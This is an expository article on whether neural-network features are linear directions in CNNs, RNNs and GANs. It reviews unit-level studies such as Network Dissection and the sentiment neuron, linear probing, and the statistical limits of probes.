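# Features as linear directions in convolutional, recurrent and generative adversarial networks

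## What it means for a feature to be a direction

An artificial neural network computes its output in stages, called layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, and passes them to the next layer. If a layer produces d numbers, they define a point in a d-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. Each coordinate of that point is the activation of one unit, or neuron. Researchers often describe what a trained network has learned in terms of directions in this space. For example, activations far along one direction can correspond to smiling faces, and activations far along another to favourable film reviews. The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that networks represent features as directions.

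Researchers define "feature" in different ways. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the paper that made the hypothesis popular, consider three definitions: any function of the input, a property that people can understand, or a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They lean towards the last but do not commit to it. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, use a broader definition, in which a feature is any concept or relation in the input that a study tries to measure inside a network or to change by altering the network's internal values. This suits experimental work because it does not assume that the network uses the property. The definition has to be extended for networks that generate pictures, because their input is not a picture and a feature must instead be a property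 of the output.

### Where the vector lies

A convolutional network (CNN), the standard image classifier of the 2010s, slides small filters across an image. Each filter produces a grid of responses, called a channel. A layer with 512 channels on a 14 by 14 grid holds 100,352 numbers, and researchers form vectors from them in several ways. The 512 channel values at a single grid position form a vector that describes one patch of the image, and a direction in that space might represent fur at that position. All 100,352 numbers together describe the whole image, and a direction among them can also depend on where the fur is. Some studies average each channel over the grid to get 512 numbers for the whole image. A "fur direction" found in one of these ways is a different mathematical object from one found in another.

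A recurrent network (RNN) reads a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, one step at a time, and carries a vector called the hidden state from each step to the next. In the simplest version, the state at step t is h(t) = tanh(W h(t−1) + U x(t) + b), where x(t) is the current input, W, U and b are learned weights, and tanh squashes each coordinate separately into the range from −1 to 1. Because the hidden state is in the same space at every step, a researcher can follow one direction through time and watch a reading for "positive review" rise at one word and drop at another. Recurrence also complicates editing, because a vector added to the state at step 5 passes through W at every later step and may have faded, grown or changed direction by step 20.

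A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other: a generator that makes images and a discriminator that learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator turns a latent code, a vector of random numbers, into an image. Researchers look for directions either in the latent space, the set of these codes, or in the generator's inner layers, which are usually convolutional and can be divided into vectors in the same ways as a CNN's layers. The network does not compute the latent code, as it does the other vectors, so reading "smiling" off a latent code means predicting a property of a face that the generator has not yet made.

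### Reading, writing and combining

Calling a feature a direction means that it can be read, written and combined with other features through vector operations. Reading a feature means taking the dot product of the activation vector with the feature's direction, a vector of length 1. Writing a feature means adding a multiple of its direction to the activations. Combining features means adding their directions, each scaled by the strength of its feature.

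Suppose a layer has three units, with smiling along s = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and glasses along g = (0, 0, 1). A face that smiles with strength 2 and wears glasses with strength 1 then has the activations

a = 2s + 1g = (1.2, 1.6, 1).

The reading for smiling is s · a = 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 + 0 × 1 = 2, and the reading for glasses is g · a = 1. Adding 3s to the activations strengthens the smile. The activations become (3, 4, 1), the reading for smiling rises to 5, and the reading for glasses stays at 1. Subtracting 2s from the original activations removes the smile and leaves (0, 0, 1). The arithmetic would be the same whether the three numbers were three channels at one position of a CNN, three units of a hidden state or three coordinates of a latent code.

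Elhage and colleagues give the general rule that the activations are a sum of direction vectors, each multiplied by the value of its feature. They caution that only the step from feature values to activations is linear. It may have taken many nonlinear steps to compute those values from the pixels.

The example was easy because s and g were at right angles. If the glasses direction is instead g = (0, 0.6, 0.8), it still has length 1 but overlaps with s (their dot product is 0.48). The same face now has activations (1.2, 2.2, 0.8). Its reading is 2.48 along s and 1.96 along g, although the true strengths are still 2 and 1. The glasses have added 0.48 to the smile reading.

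Both features can be read correctly by using different vectors for reading than for writing. The vector (0.6, 0.8, −0.6) has dot product 1 with s and 0 with the new g, so it returns exactly 2 for this face. For glasses, (−0.8, 0.6, 0.8) returns exactly 1. But the reading vector for smiling points about 31 degrees away from s, and adding it to the activations instead of s would raise the smile by 1.36 and lower the glasses by 0.48. Someone who made this mistake might conclude that the network had tangled the two features together, when the glasses weakened only because of the vector they chose to add.

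Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, turn this observation into a theory. They give each feature a representation vector, used to write it, and a probe vector, used to read it. Accurate reading requires each probe vector to be nearly orthogonal to the other features' representation vectors, but the representation vectors need not be orthogonal to one another. They prove that a feature's two vectors can even be nearly orthogonal to each other, although they must nearly coincide if both have length close to 1. The paper is about language models, but its proofs are about vectors and so apply to any layer. The weights of a linear classifier that detects smiles perfectly are therefore only a candidate for the editing direction.

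### Five claims that share a sentence

"The network has a direction for smiling" can mean any of the following.

1. A linear classifier or regression can decode the feature from the activations.
2. Adding one fixed vector changes the feature in every input.
3. The network itself uses that vector in computing its output.
4. The vector lies along a single unit.
5. All the network's features are of this kind.

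People tend to move from one of these claims to another, which is easy to miss because the evidence for each looks similar: a vector, and a picture or graph in which a named property increases. None of the first four claims guarantees the others.

A feature can be decodable from a layer even if the network doesn't use it. Suppose that, in the first version of the example, the next layer takes only two dot products with the activations, one with (0.8, −0.6, 0) and one with (0, 0, 1). Both vectors are orthogonal to s, so nothing later in the network depends on the smile, and adding 100 times s to the activations would leave the output unchanged. A classifier could still read the smile off the activations without error. Lee and colleagues cite Geiger and colleagues (2021) for the general point that decoding a feature cannot by itself establish that the model uses it.

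A successful edit is better evidence that the network uses a direction, but it is not proof. If real inputs hardly ever move the activations along a vector but the later weights respond to it strongly, adding the vector will change the output in a way that does not happen in the network's normal operation. An edit can also fail even though the network uses linear information. For example, a network might use one direction for smiles on faces seen from the front and another for faces in profile, so no single vector would work for every face. How often a single vector works has to be tested by experiment. In the discussion under an essay on the hypothesis, a commenter who had helped to test steering vectors at scale (vectors that researchers add to a language model's activations to change its behaviour) reported that many concepts "did not steer well". The commenter took this as weak evidence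 that those concepts have no linear representation, but acknowledged that the inference was not rigorous. The steering may have failed because the vectors were the wrong ones.

In some spaces, it barely makes sense to ask whether the vector lies along a single unit. The coordinate axes of word vectors are not special, because one could apply any invertible linear map to all the vectors, undo it in the weights that follow, and get an identical model with different axes. An activation function that acts on each unit separately removes this freedom and gives the layer what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis. CNN units have one, and by the same test so does the hidden state of the simple RNN above, since tanh acts on each coordinate separately. A typical latent code does not, because its random distribution is the same in every direction and, where the generator begins with a linear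 layer, one can rotate the codes and cancel the rotation in the weights.

Even where the axes are special, features need not lie along them. Elhage and colleagues list image-network neurons that respond to curves, to dog heads in a particular orientation and to cars, but they also describe neurons that respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, point out that the features could also be orthogonal but rotated away from the axes. If s in the example had a companion feature along (0.8, −0.6, 0), the two would be at right angles and could be read separately, but the first unit would respond to both.

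### From word vectors to a hypothesis

The modern form of the idea dates to 2013, when Mikolov, Yih and Zweig reported regular differences between the word vectors learned by RNN language models, which are recurrent networks trained to predict the next word. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was roughly the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman". Roughly the same vector, something like a gender direction, therefore leads from the masculine word to the feminine one in both pairs. The network looks up these word vectors in its vocabulary table rather than computing them from context, so the result did not show how its hidden state was organised.

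Researchers soon disagreed about how far the regularity extended. The usual test consists of questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?", and the answer is the word whose vector points most nearly in the same direction as b − a + c. Lee and colleagues recount that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors from 2014, scored 75% on such tests when it was introduced. On a larger benchmark with a different list of relations, which Gladkova and colleagues published in 2016, the same vectors scored below 30%. Finding a direction for gender is therefore little evidence that some other relation between words has a direction too.

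Researchers later found similar arithmetic in the latent spaces of GANs, and others found units with a recognisable meaning in all three kinds of network. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues gathered these findings under a single description, in which network representations consist of features and the features are directions. This description combines two properties. Decomposability means that the representation can be described in terms of features that are understandable independently of each other, and linearity means that each of those features has a direction. They expected both properties to be widespread, but expected features to align with single units only some of the time.

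The name caught on quickly. Lee and colleagues searched for papers that use the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" and found 2 from 2022, 149 from 2024 and 447 from 2025. (The earliest they found, from 1976, is about people imagining numbers along a line.) Much of the recent work cites the hypothesis as a reason for using linear tools but does not test it.

### The weak and the strong form

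The 2022 statement does not specify how many features it covers. Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, separated two readings in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). The weak form is that "some or many" of the features that networks use are linear directions, and the strong form is that "all (or the vast majority of)" them are. Smith thought the weak form was well supported and the strong form speculative, and argued that finding more features that are linear directions does little to support the strong form.

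The argument against the strong form draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that a system can act in accordance with a rule without containing anything that represents the rule. A chess program might move its knights correctly because of how many small procedures interact, with no vector that represents how knights move. Similarly, a convolutional layer in a CNN applies the same filter at every position, so it responds to an edge in the left half of an image just as it does to one in the right half. That knowledge about images is built into the architecture, and it would be odd to look for a direction in activation space that represents it. A defender can reply that this is not a feature in the relevant sense because it never varies between inputs, which seems fair. But this reply narrows the strong form to what the network represents explicitly, so a complete list of directions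 would no longer be a complete account of the network.

Smith also separates the hypothesis from the assumption that each direction has a meaning people can name. A network might store a counter for some internal loop along a linear direction, and nobody would recognise it from the inputs that activate it. Most studies begin from a list of nameable features, so they provide little evidence about such directions.

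In a later review of the essay, Smith rejects the strong form more firmly, saying that "is wrong" would have made a better title, and is somewhat less confident in the weak form. Smith argues that the evidence uncontroversially shows only that one can often find examples of linear directions, and that it is "a bit of a leap" from there to the weak form as first worded.

Lee and colleagues repeat the two forms but replace "the vast majority" with "all" in the strong one. A single counterexample is then enough to refute it, and they have several. Csordás and colleagues (2024) found that recurrent networks of the GRU type (gated recurrent unit) encode the position of an item in a sequence through nested, onion-like layers, and Engels and colleagues (2025) found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Smith's wording is compatible with both findings. To refute it, one would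 need to know roughly how many features a network has and what share of them are linear, and no one has such a count. Hardly anything could refute the weak form, because a defender can answer that any feature found to be nonlinear was not one of the "some".

### Model, layer, feature, dataset

The survey recommends replacing a single hypothesis about neural networks with local claims. Each claim about linear representation should specify the model, the location in the model, the feature and the dataset. It should also specify whether it concerns how a representation is formed (the step from input to activations) or how it is used (the step from activations to output).

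Lee and colleagues propose an exact condition for formation. Here, e(x) is the activations that input x produces at the chosen place, y(x) is the true value of the feature, and ℓ is a loss function that scores wrong predictions. The feature is linearly represented at that place if some matrix W and offset b exist such that the average of ℓ(W e(x) + b, y(x)) over the dataset is at most a tolerance ε. If the loss is 1 for each mistake and 0 otherwise, this average is one minus the accuracy of a linear probe.

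Each part of the specification can change whether a feature counts as linear. For example, in a language-model architecture trained on moves in the board game Othello, linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy. One could easily have concluded that the network stored the board nonlinearly. Nanda and colleagues (2023) kept the same network and board but redefined the feature as whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and linear probes reached 99%.

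If the tolerance ε is too loose, the condition can hold for any network. Suppose that 5% of the faces in a dataset wear glasses. A probe with W = 0 that always answers "no glasses" is wrong 5% of the time, so at ε = 0.05 even an untrained network meets the condition. Either the tolerance has to be stricter than the error of the best constant guess or the dataset has to be balanced. A probe can also beat chance and still have an error above ε. The survey describes a test by Reizinger and colleagues (2025) in which linear decoders predicted attributes such as an object's size and position from the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, a well-known CNN, significantly better than chance. This shows that the layer contains some linear information about those attributes, but whether that amounts to a linear representation depends on the choice of ε.

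A feature passes the survey's test of use if a specified intervention on the activations produces the corresponding change in the output. One such intervention adds a fixed vector. Another replaces the component of the activations in some subspace with the same component from a different input. The second can succeed where the first fails because it supplies a value suited to the case instead of shifting the activations by the same amount for every input. A feature can therefore pass the test even if no single vector works for every input, so the second and third claims in the list above remain separate even under the stricter definition.

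GANs fit this scheme a little awkwardly. Nothing comes before the latent code, so it has no formation to study. If the generator has no other source of randomness, all variation in the picture comes from the code, so the generator necessarily uses it in the broad sense. The remaining question is whether a straight step in latent space changes the intended feature by a predictable amount without changing the rest of the picture. In the generator's inner layers, the distinction between formation and use applies as usual.

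The survey's summary of the evidence is almost entirely about language models. Of the eighteen rows in its table of supporting cases and counterexamples, one covers a recurrent network (the GRU with the onion-like code, a counterexample), another includes an image transformer, and none covers a CNN or a GAN. This is mostly because Lee and colleagues included only work that explicitly discusses the "linear representation hypothesis". That phrase spread only after 2022, when much of the research on directions in image classifiers and image generators had already appeared under other names.

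## Single units compared with other directions

The most obvious directions to examine in a network are its individual units. In the early 2010s, researchers studied what a unit in an image network had learned by running many images through the network and looking at the few that activated the unit most strongly. If these all showed dogs, the researchers took the unit's feature to be "dog". This procedure assumes that a single unit is a better place to look for a feature than an arbitrary mixture of units.

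Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested this assumption by applying the same procedure to arbitrary mixtures of units. Let φ(x) be a layer's activations for image x. Inspecting unit i means finding the images with the largest dot product φ(x) · e, where e has a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. They replaced e with a random vector v in a network trained on handwritten digits and in AlexNet, an influential CNN from 2012, using images not used in training. In the digit network, the top images for one unit shared a rounded lower stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. AlexNet's random directions also gave sets of images that seemed to belong together. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that meaning resides in "the space, rather than the individual units".

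They judged this by eye from rows of about ten images and did not count how many units or random directions gave a coherent row. They also cited word vectors as a parallel, but the parallel is weak because word vectors lack the privileged basis that CNN units have. Answering the question required a score that could be applied in the same way to units and other directions.

### Counting detectors

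Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, provided one. They merged several image collections into a dataset with labels for 1,197 concepts, ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that a concept occupies. The method scores each unit by how well its activity outlines each concept:

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at every grid position.
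2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image and mark the region above the threshold.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept, and divide by the number that are either marked or labelled. The counts run over the whole dataset. The ratio, intersection over union (IoU), is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.
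5. If the unit's best IoU is above 0.04, call the unit a detector for that concept.
6. Count the different concepts that have at least one detector in the layer.

Suppose a unit's marked regions cover 100,000 pixels, lamps cover 150,000, and 30,000 pixels are in both. The IoU is 30,000 / (100,000 + 150,000 − 30,000), or about 0.14, which is well above the threshold. If the marked regions and the lamps cover equal areas, the unit passes once they share about 8% of their pixels. A unit can therefore count as a "lamp detector" even if it misses most lamps and responds to many other things. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes the counts but leaves the ranking of networks stable.

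Bau and colleagues used the count to test Szegedy's conclusion. The last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places has 256 units. They applied a random rotation to this 256-dimensional space and scored the 256 rotated coordinates as if they were units. The number of concepts matched fell by 80%. If all directions were equally meaningful, the rotated layer should have matched about as many concepts, though different ones. Partial rotations reduced the number by less.

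The rotation destroys no information, because the next layer could undo it. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) checked this in a longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, by retraining the upper layers of an AlexNet on either the original or the rotated activations. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two further AlexNets, and the number of concepts fell in both.

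This is evidence against Szegedy's conclusion because it covers the same kind of network and the same kind of direction, but uses the whole dataset instead of the top few images. Zhou and colleagues also found that for some concepts, such as heads, the top images of a rotated direction looked highly consistent, but over the full dataset the direction overlapped with the concept less than the best single unit did. Szegedy and colleagues may therefore have described their rows of images accurately but been misled by them about single units.

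The rotation test compares units only with random directions, and in 256 dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to almost any other direction. If a layer had a perfect direction for lamps that was not a unit, the closest of the 256 axes after a random rotation would typically still be about 80 degrees away from it. The test therefore refutes the claim that any direction is as good as a unit, but it could not have found a better direction.

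There are reasons to expect other directions to match features better than single units do. Network Dissection keeps only the best label for each unit, so it doesn't show when a unit responds to several things. Zhou and colleagues show a unit in GoogLeNet, another CNN, that responds to both horses and dogs, and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes a unit near the end of a CNN that responds most strongly to a hybrid image of a yellow dog and a bathtub. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) says such units are a main reason why researchers came to prefer directions. It also points out that dimensionality reduction often finds mixtures of units that encode a single feature.

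How well concepts align with single units also depends on how the network is built and trained. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations during training, the number of concepts detected by single units dropped significantly, although accuracy rose slightly. They suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for the axes to rotate during training. When they tripled the width of the last convolutional layer to 768 units, single units detected many more concepts at about the same accuracy, but widening the layer to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few. The increase at 768 units is consistent with concepts having shared units in the narrower layer, but the wider layer may instead have learned more concepts.

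### Switching units off in a generator

Overlap shows only that a unit is active where an object appears. In a generator, one can test whether the network uses the unit by changing it and looking at the new image. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) did this for Progressive GANs, a family of generators, trained on pictures of rooms and churches. It first scored the units by overlap, using a separate network to label the objects in each generated image. Almost no units in the first layer matched an object. Many in the middle layers did, and those in the late layers mostly matched materials, edges and colours. Many units could match the same object. In one middle layer of the living-room generator, 65 of the 512 units matched sofas.

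They then measured causes. To ablate a set of units, they set its activations to zero. To insert the set, they fixed its activations at constant values typical of the object. The average causal effect of a set of units U on an object class c is

E[area of c with U inserted] − E[area of c with U ablated],

averaged over latent codes and image positions and scaled by how common the object is. Because objects tended to depend on more than one unit, Bau and colleagues did not test units one at a time. They gave each unit a weight between 0 and 1, adjusted the weights to make the effect as large as possible while penalising large weights, and kept the 20 units that came out on top.

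Bau and colleagues removed most of the people, curtains or windows from generated conference rooms by switching off 20 of 512 units, using a different set of 20 for each type of object. Each set worked for every image. Tables and chairs got smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared, and windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as chairs were from conference rooms. The researchers suggest that the generator has learned to produce some objects as obligatory parts of a scene.

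Insertion depended even more on context. Switching on 20 "door" units at a chosen position in a picture of a church could produce a door if the position was on a building, and the door's size, material and style suited the wall around it. In the sky or on a tree, the same change produced nothing, evidently because later layers can cancel it. These units therefore fail the requirement that one fixed change should work on every input.

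In the study's best controlled experiment, Bau and colleagues spent about ten minutes picking out 20 units for which the images that activated them most contained obvious artefacts, then switched those units off. The Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, fell from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human raters preferred the repaired images 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the random control.

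The choice of units to switch off clearly matters, but the control was 20 other units rather than 20 rotated directions, so the experiment does not show that units are the best directions to edit. The result is at least as consistent with a feature spread over a few dozen units as with a feature stored in one. However, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports that interpretable units are common in both image classifiers and image generators.

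### Memory cells and the sentiment neuron

Most work on units in recurrent networks concerns the LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of RNN that carries a second vector, the memory cell, alongside its hidden state. At each step the memory changes by

c(t) = f(t) ⊙ c(t−1) + i(t) ⊙ g(t),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, g(t) is new content, and the gates f(t) and i(t) contain values between 0 and 1. Each coordinate has its own gates. If a coordinate's f stays near 1 and its i near 0, it keeps its value for as long as the gates stay that way. This gives the memory a privileged basis and makes a single coordinate a convenient place for a fact such as "we are inside a quotation".

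In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux kernel source code, and found single coordinates that tracked recognizable properties of the text. One started high on each new line and declined with every character, so it tracked the length of the line. Others switched on inside quotation marks or comments, or rose with the indentation of the code. The quotation coordinate worked over passages of about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back through only 100. It had apparently learned the pattern on short quotations and generalized to longer ones.

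Karpathy and colleagues presented these cells as examples and did not count them, compare them with mixtures of cells or change their values. Even in a very simple task, several units can track the same feature. *LSTMVis* (2016) describes an LSTM trained on artificial strings of brackets nested up to four deep. Several of the LSTM's units followed the nesting depth.

The best-known single unit in a recurrent network is the "sentiment neuron". Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels. They then ran IMDB film reviews through the network and used its memory vector after the last character to predict whether each review was positive. A linear classifier trained on the full vector reached 92.88% accuracy,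 and a threshold on the sentiment neuron alone reached 92.30%. They inferred from this small gap that the unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment.

They also fixed the unit's value at every step while the network generated text. At +1, the network produced favourable reviews. At −1, it produced mostly complaints, though some contained favourable sentences such as "Great little item." They gave samples of these texts but no success rate. Still, because they changed only this unit, the result is stronger evidence than Karpathy's examples that the network uses the unit when it predicts text.

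Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, refuted the claim about how much information the sentiment neuron holds. Using Radford's published weights, they trained three classifiers for each of four sets of reviews: one on all the units, one on all except the sentiment neuron, and one on the sentiment neuron alone.

| Accuracy (%) | All units | Without the sentiment neuron | Sentiment neuron alone |
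|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76 | 91.87 | 88.52 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 87.52 | 86.96 | 84.52 |
| Customer reviews | 91.38 | 90.72 | 88.33 |
| IMDB | 92.28 | 91.77 | 91.46 |

Removing the unit lowers accuracy by at most 0.7 points, and on the Stanford set accuracy rises slightly. The other 4,095 units therefore contain nearly all the same information. Radford's comparison could not have detected this, because when two sources carry the same information, either one does nearly as well as both. Radford's method of finding the unit may also have exaggerated its importance, because the classifier used an L1 penalty, which pushes most weights to zero and so favours a single strong unit over many weaker ones that carry the same information.

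Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford set, each on 100 randomly chosen units, and most of them beat the sentiment neuron. The comparison somewhat favors the classifiers, since each can combine 100 inputs, but it shows that sentiment is spread across the state. On the three sets of short reviews, a direction that combines many units predicts sentiment about three percentage points better than the sentiment neuron's axis does.

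Donnelly and Roegiest's ablation removes the unit from the classifier's inputs but leaves it in place while the LSTM runs. This tests whether the classifier needs the unit, whereas fixing the unit's value during generation tests whether it affects the text. The two results are compatible because the unit can strongly influence the text while other units carry the same information. When Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the model, they again found a strongly predictive unit, though with the opposite sign, so such a unit is not a fluke of one training run.

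The final state also reflects less than the sentiment of the whole review. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every review in the Stanford test set reduced the accuracy of a classifier using the final state from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to guessing. A classifier using the average state over the whole review still scored 89.13%. On the much longer IMDB reviews, one added word made little difference, but ten reduced accuracy to 50.30%.

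Later studies of sentiment mostly describe directions rather than single units. In small recurrent networks, researchers found sentiment along a line of fixed points (states that the network leaves almost unchanged). In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues found that a single direction mostly captures sentiment, and confirmed by intervention that the models use it (*Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, 2024). An earlier version of that work, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), also reports that a small number of neurons write to the direction far more strongly than the rest. One of these neurons is active on phrases like "on the other hand" when they follow something negative. Units and directions can thus both be meaningful in one network, with particular units raising or lowering the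 value along a direction.

### Directions chosen for their meaning

The rotation test did not settle whether well-chosen directions are easier to interpret than units. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) addressed this question in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* with an automatic score for how alike a direction's top images look. For each direction, they took the five images with the highest readings and averaged their pairwise similarity, measured with LPIPS, which compares images using another CNN's activations.

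Klindt and colleagues checked LPIPS against an experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, in which people saw images that strongly or weakly activated a unit and then guessed which of two new images would activate it strongly. LPIPS predicted people's choices moderately well in the early layers of ResNet-50, with an area under the curve of up to 0.71 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). It did worse in later layers, so Klindt and colleagues confined most of their analysis to an early 256-unit layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes.

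Klindt and colleagues got their best directions from k-means clustering, by grouping images with similar activations and using the centre of each group as a direction. These directions scored higher than the units and higher than directions from several other methods, including a sparse autoencoder, which also scored higher than the units. The cluster directions again did better in a simulation of the human guessing task, most clearly when similarity was based on colour and least clearly when it was based on class.

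None of this contradicts Network Dissection, because a random rotation cannot test whether some mixtures of units are better than single units when most are worse. Klindt and colleagues also added the activations of every pair of units in the layer. Most sums scored worse than the better unit of the pair, but a good fraction scored higher.

It is harder to say how much better the k-means directions are than single units. The score rewards top images that look alike, and k-means builds its directions from groups of images that produce similar activations in the layer, so this score favours k-means. Klindt and colleagues also found a gap between clusters and units in untrained networks, so part of the gap must come from the images and the architecture rather than from training. The result also comes from an early layer, which mostly represents colours and textures, so it is weak evidence about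 the later layers, where Bau and colleagues found most of their object detectors.

The same argument continues in research on language models. Researchers commonly assume that single neurons are poor units for tracing how a model computes an answer, so they use the features of a sparse autoencoder instead. Recent reports challenge this assumption by describing circuits (the sets of internal parts that produce a given output) that use single neurons and are as sparse and as faithful to the model as circuits built from autoencoder features. A basis can evidently be good for tracing a computation even if many of its directions are hard to interpret.

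### What the top examples leave out

Szegedy and colleagues noted that inspecting the images that activate a unit most explains its behavior only on that subset of inputs. If a unit is active on 500 of 10,000 images and the top 20 all show sofas, the other 480 could still show anything.

Bau and colleagues asked people to label the units of their living-room generator and compared the answers with automatic labels. People called one unit "sofa" based on its top 20 images. The automatic method, which used a sample of 1,000 images, labelled it "ceiling" because the unit was often active on ceilings beyond the top 20. Such large disagreements were uncommon. People agreed on a word for 201 of the 512 units. The automatic method gave a confident label to 154 of those, and the word was identical for 104. Most of the other labels differed only slightly, such as "curtain" for "window". The automatic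 method was also limited by its vocabulary. It had no confident label for a unit that responded to white bars at the top and bottom of the picture, because it had no word for them.

A label can also be too narrow. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) describes a language-model neuron that seemed to respond to horse racing until researchers tested it on new sentences they had written and found that it responded to racing in general. They could not have learned this from the original examples if those contained no other kind of racing. Researchers can correct such labels by testing new inputs designed to separate the possible labels, as they later did with drawn curves for curve detectors in CNNs.

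Top examples are still a quick way to get a hypothesis, and they can also be evidence against one. If the top images for a supposed sofa unit include several bathtubs, "sofa" is at best part of the answer. Supporting a label also requires the unit's activations on ordinary inputs. Radford and colleagues plotted the sentiment neuron's final value for the IMDB reviews and found two peaks, one for negative reviews and one for positive. Because that plot covers the middle of the range as well as the extremes, it is much better evidence for the label than any number of top-scoring reviews.

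## Linear classifiers trained on labelled concepts

A study of single units starts with a direction and looks for its meaning. Linear probing works the other way round: the researcher chooses a feature, labels some inputs with it, and searches a layer for a direction that predicts the labels. The procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze the trained network.
2. Run labelled inputs through it and record the activations h at one layer.
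3. Fit weights w and an offset b so that w · h + b is positive for inputs with the feature and negative for the rest. (If the feature is a quantity, fit a linear regression instead.)
4. Measure the accuracy on labelled inputs that played no part in the fit.

The points where w · h + b = 0 form a plane that separates the two groups. The vector w is perpendicular to this plane, and scaling it to length 1 gives the feature's direction. The same procedure works on the latent codes of a GAN once someone has labelled the images they produce.

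Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network. They fitted a probe after each block of ResNet-50 to predict a picture's ImageNet class. To keep the probes small, they averaged each channel over its spatial grid.

| Place in ResNet-50 | Channels | Probe error |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 3 | 0.99 |
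| Block 1 | 256 | 0.94 |
| Block 3 | 256 | 0.88 |
| Block 7 | 512 | 0.76 |
| Block 8 | 1,024 | 0.77 |
| Block 13 | 1,024 | 0.51 |
| Block 14 | 2,048 | 0.41 |
| Block 16 | 2,048 | 0.31 |

The error falls at every block except the eighth. Later probes have more inputs, which could account for part of the fall. But the error also drops from 0.77 to 0.51 across blocks that all have 1,024 channels, and it rises at the eighth block, where the number of channels doubles.

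A linear classifier predicts the class better from a late layer than from an early one because the layers change the form of the information. They cannot add information about the image, since each layer computes its activations from the previous layer's. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion and a printout of the same file as raw bytes. The bytes contain at least as much information, but only the picture would let a person recognise the danger quickly.

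The classes in this experiment were the ones the network had learned to predict, and training directly pushes the last layer to make them linearly separable. It doesn't directly push the earlier layers to do so, which makes the steady fall in probe error more surprising. Separability can also arise without training. In a small CNN for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that probe error fell from 8% to 2% over the first layers before any training. Most of the gain came from the first ReLU, the operation that replaces negative values with zero.

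### Why a perfect fit can mean nothing

A linear classifier with enough input dimensions can separate points into almost any two classes. In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how many of the 2^N ways of dividing N points in d dimensions into two classes a hyperplane can achieve (Orhan, 2014, *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*). The only assumption is that the points are in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent.

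*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines Cover's argument for planes through the origin. Write C(N, d) for the number of separable labellings, and add one more point. For some labellings of the old points, a separating plane can pass exactly through the new point. Tilting that plane slightly puts the new point on either side, so the labelling can be extended in two ways. Every other labelling can be extended in only one. Requiring the plane to pass through a given point uses up one dimension, so there are C(N, d−1) labellings of the first kind, and

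C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1).

For three points in two dimensions, this gives C(2, 2) + C(2, 1) = 4 + 2 = 6 of the 8 labellings. In general, C(N, d) is twice the sum of the first d binomial coefficients of N−1. If N is at most d, this count includes every labelling. If N = 2d, the sum contains half of the coefficients, so a plane can separate the points for exactly half of all labellings.

Suppose someone labels each of 1,024 images by tossing a coin and records the activations of a 512-unit layer. If the activations are in general position, there is a 50% chance that some direction separates heads from tails perfectly. An offset b acts as one extra dimension and raises the chance to about 52%. With 512 images or fewer, a separating direction always exists. Real activations may not be in general position, in which case fewer labellings are separable, as *Separation Capacity of Scattering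 Networks* (2026) notes. But a researcher with a few hundred images and a large layer should still expect a perfect fit to any labels.

This kind of success disappears on held-out data, because a plane fitted to labels assigned by coin toss will classify only about half of new images correctly. Control labels test the rest of the procedure. If a probe trained on random labels scores above chance on the test set, information has leaked between the training and test sets, for example because the test set contains near-copies of training images.

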